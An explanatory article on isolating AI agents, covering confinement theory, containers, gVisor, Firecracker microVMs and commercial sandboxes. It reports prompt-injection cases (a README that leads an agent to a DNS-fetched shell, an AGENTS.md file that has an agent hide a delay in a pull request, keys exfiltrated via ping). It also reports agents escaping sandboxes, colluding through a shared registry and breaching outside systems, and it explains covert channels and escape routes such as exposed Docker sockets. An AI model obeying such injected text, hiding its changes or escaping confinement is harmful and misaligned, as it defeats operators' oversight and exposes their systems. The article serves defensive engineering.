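# Isolation, disposable environments and policy enforcement for AI agents

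## AI agents, the threats they bring and the principles of confinement

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, run code and act on the results. Companies use agents to write and repair software, search documents and operate online services. Unlike a chatbot, an agent doing this work needs a machine to run commands on, tokens for accessing other services, and usually a network connection. If someone deceives the agent or it makes a mistake, it can use the same access to delete files, leak secrets or break into other systems.

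Isolation, disposable environments and policy enforcement limit the damage an AI agent can cause. Isolation restricts what the agent's code can reach. A disposable environment exists for one task and is then deleted, ideally along with anything an attacker left in it. Policy enforcement checks each request against rules before it takes effect. Most of these methods come from operating systems, browsers and cloud computing, where engineers have long had to run programs they do not trust.

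Agents have made confinement more urgent. According to NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported in the summer of 2026 that agents had acted outside their intended boundaries. The reported behavior included escaping from a laboratory environment to the open internet and gaining access to other companies' systems. Those agents ran with reduced model safeguards, so the reports are weak evidence of how often ordinary products misbehave, but they show that current agents can get past isolation that their developers relied on.

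### How an agent works

The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, runs the loop and carries out the tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

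An employee might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test in a company's repository and open a pull request, a proposed change that a person can review before it enters the main code. The agent needs access to a package registry (the server from which it downloads the project's libraries) and a model API (the network service that takes prompts and returns the model's responses). It also needs a token for the repository and a way to return its changes. The model first outputs the test command, and the harness runs it and adds the error message to the prompt. The model then outputs a request to read the source file named in the error, and the loop continues until the test passes. By then the prompt contains the employee's request alongside documentation, comments in library code and the output of programs that strangers wrote.

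All of this reaches the model as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably separates the employee's instructions from other text that looks like instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) contrasts this with a conventional online service, where programmers fix the logic in code and keep it separate from the data. In an agent, the model selects the next action from the content of its context, so a document can redirect the tool calls. The attacker does not need to defeat a login, because the agent already has the authority the attacker wants to use.

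*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organizations, describes how other parts of computing have dealt with similar confusions. Processors can mark regions of memory as data and refuse to execute them, and databases accept prepared statements, which keep a visitor's input separate from the query. Prompts have no equivalent. Developers train models to respect markers around untrusted text, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them. A strict rule to ignore every instruction found in a file would also break useful work. The README file in the example may explain how to install the test framework, and without those instructions the agent could not run the test.

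### Who can cause harm

Researchers most often discuss an outside attacker who controls none of the company's systems but can put text where the agent will read it. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's security researchers. Their repository's README gave ordinary setup steps. A package failed on first use and recommended an initialization command, which the agent ran to fix what looked like a routine error. The command fetched the attacker's code from a record in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, and ran it, giving the attacker an interactive shell with the developer's privileges. The repository itself contained no malicious code, so no review of it could have found the payload.

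An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. It may misread the task and delete the wrong directory, or weaken the test instead of fixing the bug. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a more serious case from OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, in which some model-level safeguards were off. Agents in separate sandboxes (environments that limit what the code inside can reach) used a shared package-registry service to communicate with one another and bypass network restrictions. While pursuing their evaluation tasks, and with nobody outside directing them, they compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

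Unlike an injected document, a malicious package or tool can run code directly without persuading the model of anything, but it can also use that code to inject instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a library, written by a red team, that detected Codex's environment and created an AGENTS.md file, a project guide that coding agents treat as trusted. The file told the agent to insert a five-minute delay into the program and to leave the change out of the pull request's summary. The team had switched off the agent's internet access, but the harmful change could still leave in the pull request. OpenAI responded that the attack adds little to the risk of any compromised dependency. That is true of the code execution, but the attacker also gets a change submitted under the agent's name, with a misleading description written by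 the agent.

Public cloud providers run many customers' workloads on shared hardware, so another tenant on the agent's machine is a threat. That tenant can look for a side channel, a path by which information leaks accidentally through timing or shared hardware. For instance, one program can time its own memory accesses to infer which parts of the processor's cache another program has just used. Forough and colleagues also cite the LeftoverLocals vulnerability, in which data left behind in shared GPU memory let one tenant reconstruct another's conversation with a model.

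The infrastructure operator has more power than any neighbor because it controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. It can therefore read or change the unprotected memory of every guest. A dishonest employee of the cloud company has the same power, as does an intruder who has taken over its management systems. In the example, the operator could copy the repository token, the source code and the prompts.

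### Protecting the host and protecting the agent

The company needs to protect the host and everything beyond it from the agent when the threat is an injected document, a bad package or a model error, and to protect the agent from the host when the threat is a cloud operator. These tasks require different mechanisms. Containers and microVMs limit what the code inside them can reach, but the host can still see inside them. A trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the hardware closes to the host's operating system and hypervisor, prevents this but does not limit what the agent sends out through its permitted connections. Forough and colleagues state explicitly that such hardware will faithfully run an agent hijacked by a document.

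An ordinary sandbox and a trusted execution environment differ in their trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For an ordinary sandbox, it contains the host's operating system, the isolation software, the policy and the component that checks requests. A trusted execution environment removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from this base but leaves the processor and its firmware. Neither base should include the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about the model's behavior and requires every interface the model can reach to withstand hostile use, as an operating system's kernel must withstand a hostile program.

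A company cannot rely on a single isolation boundary both to keep the host from reading an agent's data and to contain the agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) considers an agent that shares a confidential VM (a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment) with its supervisor, the component that checks the agent's requests and carries out the permitted ones. The host cannot read either of them, but an agent that takes over the VM also takes over the supervisor, the policy and the logs.

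### The confinement problem

Access control limits what a program may read, but not what it does with the data afterwards. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote. Even if the service can read only what the customer has granted, it may pass that data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem, and noted that a leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer because it generally leaves no evidence. Users of a coding agent will notice within minutes if it fails to fix a test, but may not notice for months that it copied a token.

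Lampson listed ways a service could leak a customer's data. It could remember the data until the service's owner next called it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its work. It could open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by checking whether the file is locked. Finally, it could vary its use of the processor and disk so that a program running at the same time can detect the slowdown. This last channel is noisy, but suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the service has any effect on the other program's speed.

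He sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Later writers also count misused storage as covert. A covert channel in the current sense resembles a side channel, except that the sender leaks on purpose. All three kinds of path occur in a coding agent's work. A package cache that several runs can write to is storage, and the agents in the OpenAI incident used a shared registry service as storage too. The pull request, the prompts to the model API and even the names of the packages the agent requests are legitimate channels whose content the agent chooses. Processor load is a covert channel to a neighboring tenant.

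The simplest rule that ensures confinement is total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. Lampson dismissed it as impractical, and an agent under this rule could not reach its model API. His second rule, transitivity, is more useful because it lets a confined program call others, but any program it calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The test runner, the downloaded libraries and any helper agents therefore belong inside the same limits as the agent. Products do not always meet this standard. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the harness's own shell tool but not tools from outside servers, which have to supply their own safeguards. Whoever connects such a server has to trust it or confine it separately.

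Lampson proposed masking the remaining channels, which means that the caller determines everything that goes into them. If a customer states the price in a purchase order, for example, the service has no room to hide data in the bill. The company can mask the registry channel by fixing the list of packages in advance. It cannot mask the pull request, because it deployed the agent to find a fix it does not yet know. For that channel, it can only restrict the form of the change and review what arrives.

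Blocking covert channels completely may require slowing the program down or generating false disk activity. Lampson proposed a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the channel's capacity. How much that helps depends on the secret's size. At one bit per second, copying a gigabyte of source code would take about 250 years. A 40-character token holds at most about 240 bits if each character comes from an alphabet of 64, so it would leak in about four minutes. Bandwidth limits can protect bulk data, but a secret as short as a token is safer kept outside the sandbox.

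### The reference monitor

A year before Lampson's note, a panel working for the US Air Force had tackled the related problem of how to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), observed that existing defenses put a barrier around the machine and its users. A barrier doesn't help against a malicious user, who already has legitimate access and can write programs. A coding agent is in the same position, since the company gives it access and asks it to write code. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) explains that the panel chose the term "malicious user" partly to avoid arguments over motive, since the defense did not need to distinguish a foreign agent from a disgruntled employee. For the same reason, the limits on an AI agent do not need to depend on whether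 a README misled it, a package took over its process or training gave it a bad goal.

The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required any implementation to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

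Anderson checked a Honeywell system of the day against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while handling input and output for the user, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is considered the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

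The same questions expose weak designs for the coding agent. If the harness keeps its list of permitted commands in a file that the agent's shell can edit, the check is not tamperproof. If a filter covers the shell but not a tool that makes its own network connections, the check is not always invoked. If a second language model decides what to allow, nobody can analyze the check completely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the requirements as a checklist and counts a side channel as a failure to check every access.

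A reference monitor also has limits. Anderson assumed that the system had identified its users correctly, that the hardware worked and that guards protected the building. More important for agents, the monitor checks only whether an action is permitted, whatever its purpose. It would allow a pull request that contains a hidden five-minute delay, for example, because the request breaks no access rule.

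### Least privilege and complete mediation

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, on the ground that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an error, and it also reduces the number of programs that investigators must examine after a misuse. Applied to the coding agent, the principle gives something like this:

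| Resource | The task needs | The task does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Reading and writing one working copy | Other files on the machine |
| Package registry | Downloading packages | Publishing packages, or reaching other addresses through the registry |
| Model API | Sending prompts and receiving responses | Account settings or other projects' data |
| Repository token | Pushing one new branch and opening a pull request | Merging into the main code, or reading other repositories |

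The table is easy to write for one task but hard to write for all of them. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer selects its permissions once. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and what the task requires can change halfway through. For example, a bug fix may require a library from a registry that nobody listed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such requests into exact and verifiably correct permissions as an open research problem. In practice, companies either grant somewhat more permissions than each task needs or accept that some tasks will fail.

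Complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's version of Anderson's second requirement, means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They required these checks during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A setup script that installs packages before the sandbox's rules take effect would break the principle. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since someone may have withdrawn the authority in the meantime. A token that stays valid for a year lets a system reuse a check in this way.

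A single gap in an agent's checks can let an attacker steal secrets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a prompt hidden in a code file instructed the agent to read secret keys and send them out with ping, a command that tests whether another machine responds. Ping first looks up the machine's name, and this lookup sent the keys, which were embedded in the name, to the attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly let ping run without approval.

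Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's less famous principles also apply to agents. The principle of least common mechanism is to minimize what users share, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. OpenAI's package service was such a mechanism. The principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. If a designer forgets to permit a legitimate request, it fails and somebody complains, whereas an action mistakenly left off a list of forbidden ones succeeds and nobody may notice.

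### Why training and detectors are not enough

Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests and to give the user's instructions priority over text from a web page. They add detectors, usually other models, that scan inputs for injected instructions or judge whether a command is safe. These measures can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks, but their success rate is measured only on attacks that someone has tried, and an attacker can try others. If an injection works once in a hundred attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This calculation understates the risk because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Attackers who adapt their text to a particular detector have repeatedly got past it, and they can optimize against a model and its detector together.

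Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a July 2026 demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a research organization. Instructions hidden in an open-source library led Claude Code and Codex, in modes that run apparently safe commands without asking a person, to classify a malicious script as routine and execute it. Better training may well stop that particular text from working, but testing cannot show that no other text would work. In 1972, Anderson made the same complaint about teams that tried to break into computers. They could reveal flaws, but finding none would have proved nothing about the system's security.

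An enforced limit gives a different kind of assurance. If the sandbox has no route to an address, no prompt can create one. This assurance holds only while the trusted computing base works and every path runs through the check. The OpenAI incident showed that capable agents can find a path that bypasses it. Some critics conclude that sufficiently capable agents will escape any confinement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues instead that the incident violated specific principles, including complete mediation and least privilege, and so calls for better implementations. This explains the incident well enough but leaves open whether engineers can find every unchecked path in a large shared service before an agent does.

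Training and detectors are still useful because they cover what the limits cannot. A policy permits the pull request as a whole, and only something that understands code can notice that the change is harmful or decline to write it. Reducing the number of bad attempts also gives an agent fewer chances to find a flaw in the sandbox. To combine the two kinds of control, NVIDIA sensibly proposes that a detector's risk score may tighten an agent's permissions but must never extend them. An attacker who fools the detector then gains no access beyond what the policy already allowed.

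## Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but to open a file, start another program or send a packet, it must make a system call. This is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. When a test runner opens a source file, it places the call's number and the file's path where the kernel reads them, then executes an instruction that switches the processor to a privileged mode. The kernel finds the file, checks the program's permissions and returns a number that the program uses for later reads.

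The kernel controls the whole machine, so a bug in the code that handles a system call can give an attacker the same control. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of this code an untrusted program can reach and what other defenses an attacker must get past. Suppose the coding agent's test suite loads a malicious package, which tries to open a file of secret keys elsewhere on the host. The routes taken by the test runner's legitimate call and the package's hostile one depend on whether the sandbox is a container, an operating-system sandbox, gVisor or a microVM.

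### Containers

A container is a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has a restricted view of the system. Linux has no single container feature, so Docker and similar tools build containers from several kernel features. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the main ones. Namespaces give the group its own process numbers, user numbers and network interfaces, and usually its own tree of files. Control groups, or cgroups, limit its processor time and memory. Seccomp filters its system calls by number and argument.

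The test runner's call goes straight to the host's kernel. Seccomp checks the call's number, and the kernel then looks up the path in the container's file tree and opens the file. The package's call fails because the key file does not exist in that tree. Seccomp would not have stopped this call. Its filter can detect an attempt to open a file but cannot follow the pointer to the path, so it cannot allow one file and refuse another.

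An attacker can reach the host by exploiting one bug in its kernel through any system call that the filter allows. A stricter filter exposes fewer such bugs but breaks more software. According to Agache and colleagues, a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, plus 52 variants of ioctl, a catch-all call for controlling devices. A coding agent installs whatever its task requires, so its operator can rarely limit it to a short list of calls.

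Docker, the company that made containers popular, now argues that they suit agents poorly. It says sharing a kernel was acceptable while developers ran code they had written and reviewed, because the danger was a bug in their own software. TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* quotes Docker's president, Mark Cavage, as saying that containers are designed on the assumption that nobody changes an image after it starts, whereas an agent begins by installing packages and editing files. Docker has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative, but the mismatch is real, and it pushes operators toward looser filters, which weaken the container's isolation.

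### Operating-system sandboxes

Developers often want an agent to work on the files already on their laptop, without building an image first. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a process submit a list of directories and the operations permitted in each. The kernel enforces the list on that process and on every program it starts. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove any. Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS, and bubblewrap is a small Linux program that runs a single command in its own namespaces.

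The test runner's call again goes to the host's kernel, which now also checks the file's location against the rules. The kernel opens the source file because it is in the project directory. It refuses to open the key file, though the package may be able to see that the file exists. An attacker still has to defeat only the host's kernel, and on a laptop full of personal data, a careless rule may let the attacker reach some of that data without doing so.

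Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source tool that applies such limits for the life of the process. The tool has no native Windows version, so on Windows it runs on the Linux kernel in Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux. According to NVIDIA, its sandbox for coding agents, OpenShell, uses Landlock for files and seccomp for system calls. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) reports that OpenShell fixes its file and process rules when it creates a sandbox, but lets administrators change the network rules while the agent runs. None of these tools needs to boot anything, so they start quickly and are easy to adopt.

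### gVisor's user-space kernel

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry runs in user space, as an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges. Docker explains that it intercepts every system call and handles it with its own implementation of Linux networking, file systems and memory management. When the Sentry needs something from the host, such as data from a disk, it makes its own heavily filtered system call.

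The test runner's call therefore ends in the Sentry, which follows the path in its own file tree and fetches the contents if it does not already have them. The key file is not in that tree. An attacker must find a bug in the Sentry, then a second one in the host's kernel that the Sentry's few permitted calls can trigger. Pillar Security, a company that tests AI products, points out that this arrangement makes gVisor's own correctness critical to security.

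Interception also adds time to every system call. The delay matters little for a program that mostly computes, but it slows a build that opens thousands of small files. A program that uses a Linux feature missing from the Sentry will fail. However, gVisor needs no special processor support, so it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines. Pillar Security reports that Modal, a cloud company, runs more than 20,000 containers this way.

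### MicroVMs

A virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel, memory and virtual devices such as disks. Modern processors run the guest's kernel directly, in a mode where sensitive operations return control to the host. KVM, part of the Linux kernel, manages this mode. A host program called the virtual machine monitor starts the guest and emulates its devices. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few emulated devices, built to start fast.

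Here the guest's kernel follows the path and opens the file, so the test runner's call never reaches the host's kernel. If the contents are not yet in the guest's memory, the guest's kernel requests numbered disk sectors through a queue it shares with the monitor. According to Browserbase, the monitor then reads from an ordinary host file that serves as the guest's disk. The package cannot reach the key file, because its virtual disk does not contain the file and a request for sectors cannot include a host path.

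An attacker who exploits the guest's kernel gains full control of the guest. Agache and colleagues expect this, so they treat the guest's kernel as untrusted and let programs use all of its features. This avoids the tradeoff between features and security that containers face. To escape the guest, the attacker needs a flaw in the monitor or in KVM. The host can confine the monitor, which is an ordinary process, but KVM is part of the host's kernel, so a serious flaw there can expose the host directly.

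### How Firecracker works

AWS built Firecracker, the best-known microVM monitor, for its Lambda service, which runs customers' short programs on shared servers. Lambda had previously put each program in a container and each customer in a separate virtual machine. AWS's engineers were dissatisfied with the containers and found it difficult to pack work into virtual machines of fixed sizes. The usual monitor at the time, QEMU, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and emulated over 40 devices. AWS kept KVM, which adds about 120,000 lines, and replaced QEMU with roughly 50,000 lines of Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors.

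Most of the saving came from omitting features. The 2020 version of Firecracker emulated a network card, disks, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The network card and disks follow virtio, an open standard in which guest and monitor exchange requests through shared queues. Firecracker implements its virtio disk in about 1,400 lines of code. Northflank, a cloud company, lists vsock and a balloon device, which reclaims memory from a guest, as later additions. Firecracker's documentation also mentions an optional source of random numbers.

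Vsock connects guest and host without a network. It identifies each end by a pair of numbers instead of an internet address, so a harness on the host can send commands into a microVM that has no network card. The host program must treat every message from the guest as hostile, since a compromised guest can send anything. Agache and colleagues make the same point about the protocol between Lambda's guests and the process that manages them, which serves many customers at once.

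Firecracker gives the guest a virtual disk and does not share folders from the host. File system code is large and complicated, and this design keeps it in the guest's kernel, inside the isolation boundary. A developer who wants the agent to edit a folder on a laptop therefore has to copy the folder in or choose a virtual machine monitor that supports sharing.

Rate limiters restrict how much each guest can use its disks and network. Each limiter is a token bucket, which gains tokens at a fixed rate up to a maximum and loses some with every operation or byte. When the bucket is empty, the guest waits. This prevents a busy guest from slowing others and limits how much host processor time a guest can use through its devices. Limiting bandwidth does little to protect a short secret such as an access token.

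The last component, a wrapper called the jailer, limits what an attacker who has already taken over the monitor can do. Firecracker runs one process per microVM, and the jailer confines that process before the guest boots. It locks the process into a directory that holds little besides the files this microVM needs, gives it separate namespaces, removes its privileges and applies a seccomp filter. In 2020 the filter allowed 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 ioctl variants, 22 of them for KVM. The list of permitted calls was about a tenth as long as the one for a typical Ubuntu installation. Current versions filter each thread separately. Containers use largely the same mechanisms, but the jailer applies them to a small program whose needs its developers know exactly.

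### Speed and memory

Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that a Firecracker microVM reached application code in under 125 milliseconds and needed less than 5 MB of memory beyond what the guest used, and that one host could create up to 150 microVMs per second. They measured boot times on a 48-core server, using guests with one virtual processor and 256 MB of memory. When they started 50 guests at a time, 99 percent of the preconfigured Firecracker guests booted within 146 milliseconds.

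Memory overhead mattered more to AWS's costs. In the same tests, it was about 3 MB per guest for Firecracker and about 131 MB for QEMU. A server with a terabyte of memory can hold about 8,000 guests of 128 MB each. The overhead for that many guests would total about 24 GB with Firecracker and about 1 TB with QEMU.

The guest's configuration can affect startup time more than the choice of monitor. In the tests, Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start than the stripped-down kernel, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker does not emulate. Even 125 milliseconds was too slow when a customer's request was waiting, so Lambda kept a small pool of microVMs already running. The average pool size equals the creation rate multiplied by the creation time, so creating eight microVMs per second at 0.125 seconds each requires an average of one spare.

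Most current figures for agent sandboxes come from vendors. Agent Sandbox's *Firecracker Sandbox* gives a figure for Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers across many machines. Novita AI (2026) advertises another, and Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers* reports a range from the hosting company Fly.io.

| Sandbox | Isolation | Reported start time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
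| Daytona | Container | About 90 ms | Pillar Security |
| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox example | Firecracker microVM | Roughly 125 ms | Agent Sandbox |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | About 150 ms | Pillar Security |
| Novita Sandbox | Firecracker microVM | Under 200 ms on average | Novita AI |
| Fly.io Sprites | Firecracker microVM | 1 to 12 seconds | Techzine |

These numbers measure different intervals. The Kubernetes figure appears to repeat the 2020 headline figure, and Fly.io counts the time until a machine with permanent storage comes online. Even so, start time is a weak reason to choose a container for an agent, because the gap between the container and the fastest microVMs is well under a tenth of a second, and an agent usually waits longer than that for one model response.

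Disk and network performance may matter more. In 2020 a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and about 15 gigabits per second of network traffic where the host achieved 44. AWS's engineers expected to improve both, so these figures are a poor guide to current versions. But installing packages and compiling code involve many small file operations, so a company choosing a sandbox for coding agents would benefit from timing its own builds.

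### Kata, Docker, Kubernetes and Nitro

Firecracker runs microVMs, but companies also need software to prepare images, place guests on servers and connect them to existing tools. Several products now do this.

Kata Containers lets Kubernetes start each pod, its basic unit of one or more containers, inside a virtual machine. An administrator selects Kata with the RuntimeClass setting, and developers don't have to change their container images. The Stack reports that Microsoft's Azure uses Kata to keep untrusted pods away from trusted ones, and that IBM uses it for services that run strangers' code. Kata works with several virtual machine monitors, including Firecracker. Firecracker does not share host folders, which is how a container usually gets its files, so an administrator who uses it with Kata must configure storage based on virtual disks.

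Kata also needs access to KVM, which many rented virtual machines do not provide. AWS therefore demonstrated Kata on bare-metal servers, which a customer rents whole. Techzine's *AWS breidt EC2 uit met ondersteuning voor geneste virtualisatie* reports that AWS has since allowed nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another, on three instance families. Nested virtualization makes Kata cheaper to try but adds another layer of software between the guest and the hardware.

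The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox manages sandboxes but relies on another component to isolate them. It lets a cluster define a sandbox in a template, create copies on request and keep some running in advance. The Firecracker example keeps two microVMs running. According to The Stack, Kata or gVisor can provide the isolation. AWS Labs publishes a version for Amazon's managed Kubernetes service with a gVisor tier and a standard tier that uses ordinary containers. Agents in Agent Sandbox may therefore share the host's kernel, depending on the configuration.

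Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a separate microVM on the developer's own computer. Each microVM has its own Docker service, so the agent can build and start containers without controlling the ones on the host. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* dates the product's launch to March 2026. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a version that runs on Docker's infrastructure and takes the same commands.

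AWS Nitro Sandboxes, the newest of these products, launched on November 9, 2026 (Cross, 2026, *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*). AWS describes it as a building block that gives a container or pod the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine. It uses Nitro, the hypervisor that already separates AWS customers' virtual machines. According to *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), a customer's machine supplies the processors and memory for its sandboxes, but each sandbox runs beside that machine as a direct guest of Nitro, which avoids the extra layer of nested virtualization.

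Nitro Sandboxes has an isolated mode, which protects the customer's machine and neighboring workloads from the sandbox, and a confidential mode, which also protects the sandbox's memory from the machine's administrators. Vaughan-Nichols considers the product trustworthy because Nitro has been used in production for almost a decade. That record is good evidence that the hypervisor is trustworthy, but weaker evidence for the new software that creates sandboxes and passes data to them.

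AWS charges nothing extra for the feature, but it has limits. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists a maximum of five sandboxes per virtual processor, no direct access to graphics processors, and half the compute on instances whose cores run two threads at once. The first limit will constrain a company that runs hundreds of mostly idle agents on one machine. AWS also sells Lambda MicroVMs, which start Firecracker guests from saved snapshots.

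Cloud providers use different designs. According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare uses containers, with a lighter mechanism inside the JavaScript engine for small jobs; Google's managed Agent Sandbox uses gVisor; Azure uses microVMs under Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor; and AWS uses Firecracker.

### Comparing the tools

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), from the security company Kudelski, compares nono, OpenShell, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox. These tools cover both main types of sandbox design. OpenShell and nono restrict programs on a shared kernel, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox start a microVM.

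TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested four sandboxes against six kinds of attack in September 2026, using a fake application whose configuration file was full of API keys. The four were Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono, and two products TNG had developed itself, a safety wrapper and a Docker container. None of them blocked everything, though the consultants judged each better than no sandbox. Because TNG was testing two of its own products, its ranking deserves less weight than the finding that all four let something through. The setup suggests that they did so partly because a key stored in the project folder is inside the boundary as soon as the agent receives the folder, which a microVM would not have changed.

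### Bugs in kernels and monitors

A container, a Landlock sandbox and a microVM all depend on code that may contain undiscovered flaws, and AI has made it easier to search for them. LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* cites SandboxEscapeBench, which tested nine models on 18 container-escape scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped about half the time. Alex Zenla, who cites the result, founded a company that sells stronger isolation. The test environments also contained weaknesses for the models to find, so the rate does not carry over to a well-maintained server. But both models are about a year old, and today's are considerably better at this kind of work.

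The main remedy is to patch quickly, and a microVM operator has more to patch than a container operator: the guest's kernel, the monitor and the host's kernel. AWS's engineers replaced Lambda's servers rather than updating them in place, because they had found it extremely hard to keep a large fleet consistent with in-place updates. They terminated each server, started a new one from a corrected image, and then checked that the correction had reached the whole fleet. Some companies also limit what an attacker can reach through a single escape. Trickest's *Why We Built a Slower Sandbox* argues for giving each sandbox its own cloud instance, so that an attacker who defeats the guest's kernel finds no other sandbox on the same operating system. This makes sandboxes slower to start, as the title indicates, and still leaves the provider's hypervisor to defend.

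### Shared folders and control sockets

Many escapes exploit how the operator set up the sandbox and require no flaw in the kernel or monitor. The most common route is a shared folder. If an agent can write to a folder on the host, it can change files that a program outside the sandbox will later run or load, such as a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically) or an editor's settings. The attacker's code then runs on the developer's laptop the next time they save a change, even though the microVM has worked as designed.

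In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's red team considers it mandatory to block writes outside the workspace and writes to configuration files even inside it. The team recommends a separate kernel for the sandbox but does not consider it mandatory. This ranking makes sense for a developer's machine, where an agent can easily reach files that start other programs. On a server shared by several customers, a separate kernel should have higher priority.

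Programs send commands to Docker's service through a local connection called a socket. The service normally runs with full privileges on the host, so any program that can reach the socket can start a container with access to the host's files. In the SandboxEscapeBench results that Zenla cites, leading models escaped every time when the test included an exposed Docker socket, a privileged container or a writable host folder. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that one flaw involving the Docker socket affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, and that developers have fixed most of the flaws the researchers found.

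Operators can close these openings with existing technology. They can keep host sockets out of the sandbox, make shared folders read-only, or copy the project in and have a person or a separate program review the changes before they are copied back. Developer products often offer a shared folder instead because it is more convenient than copying.

### Graphics processors

Training a model or running one locally requires a graphics processor (GPU), which virtual machines usually reach through passthrough. The host assigns the physical device to one guest, whose driver then controls it almost directly. This is fast, but it exposes a complicated device and its firmware to untrusted code. Firecracker's developers excluded passthrough to keep the attack surface small. Northflank notes that E2B, Fly.io Sprites and Vercel Sandbox inherit this limit, and Nitro Sandboxes has it too.

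A company that needs a GPU inside the sandbox can use Kata with a monitor that supports passthrough, although such a monitor contains more code. Most coding agents do not need a GPU because they reach their model over the network. If an agent needs one only occasionally, the company can run the GPU work in a separate service to which the agent submits jobs, but that service is another interface that must withstand hostile input.

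### Leakage through shared processors

MicroVMs that share a physical core can leak data to each other even if their software has no flaws. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), one core runs two threads at once, and the caches and execution units they share give each thread a side channel to the other. Processors also begin operations before confirming that the program is allowed to perform them. They discard the results of forbidden operations, but traces remain in the caches, and attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown recover data from those traces.

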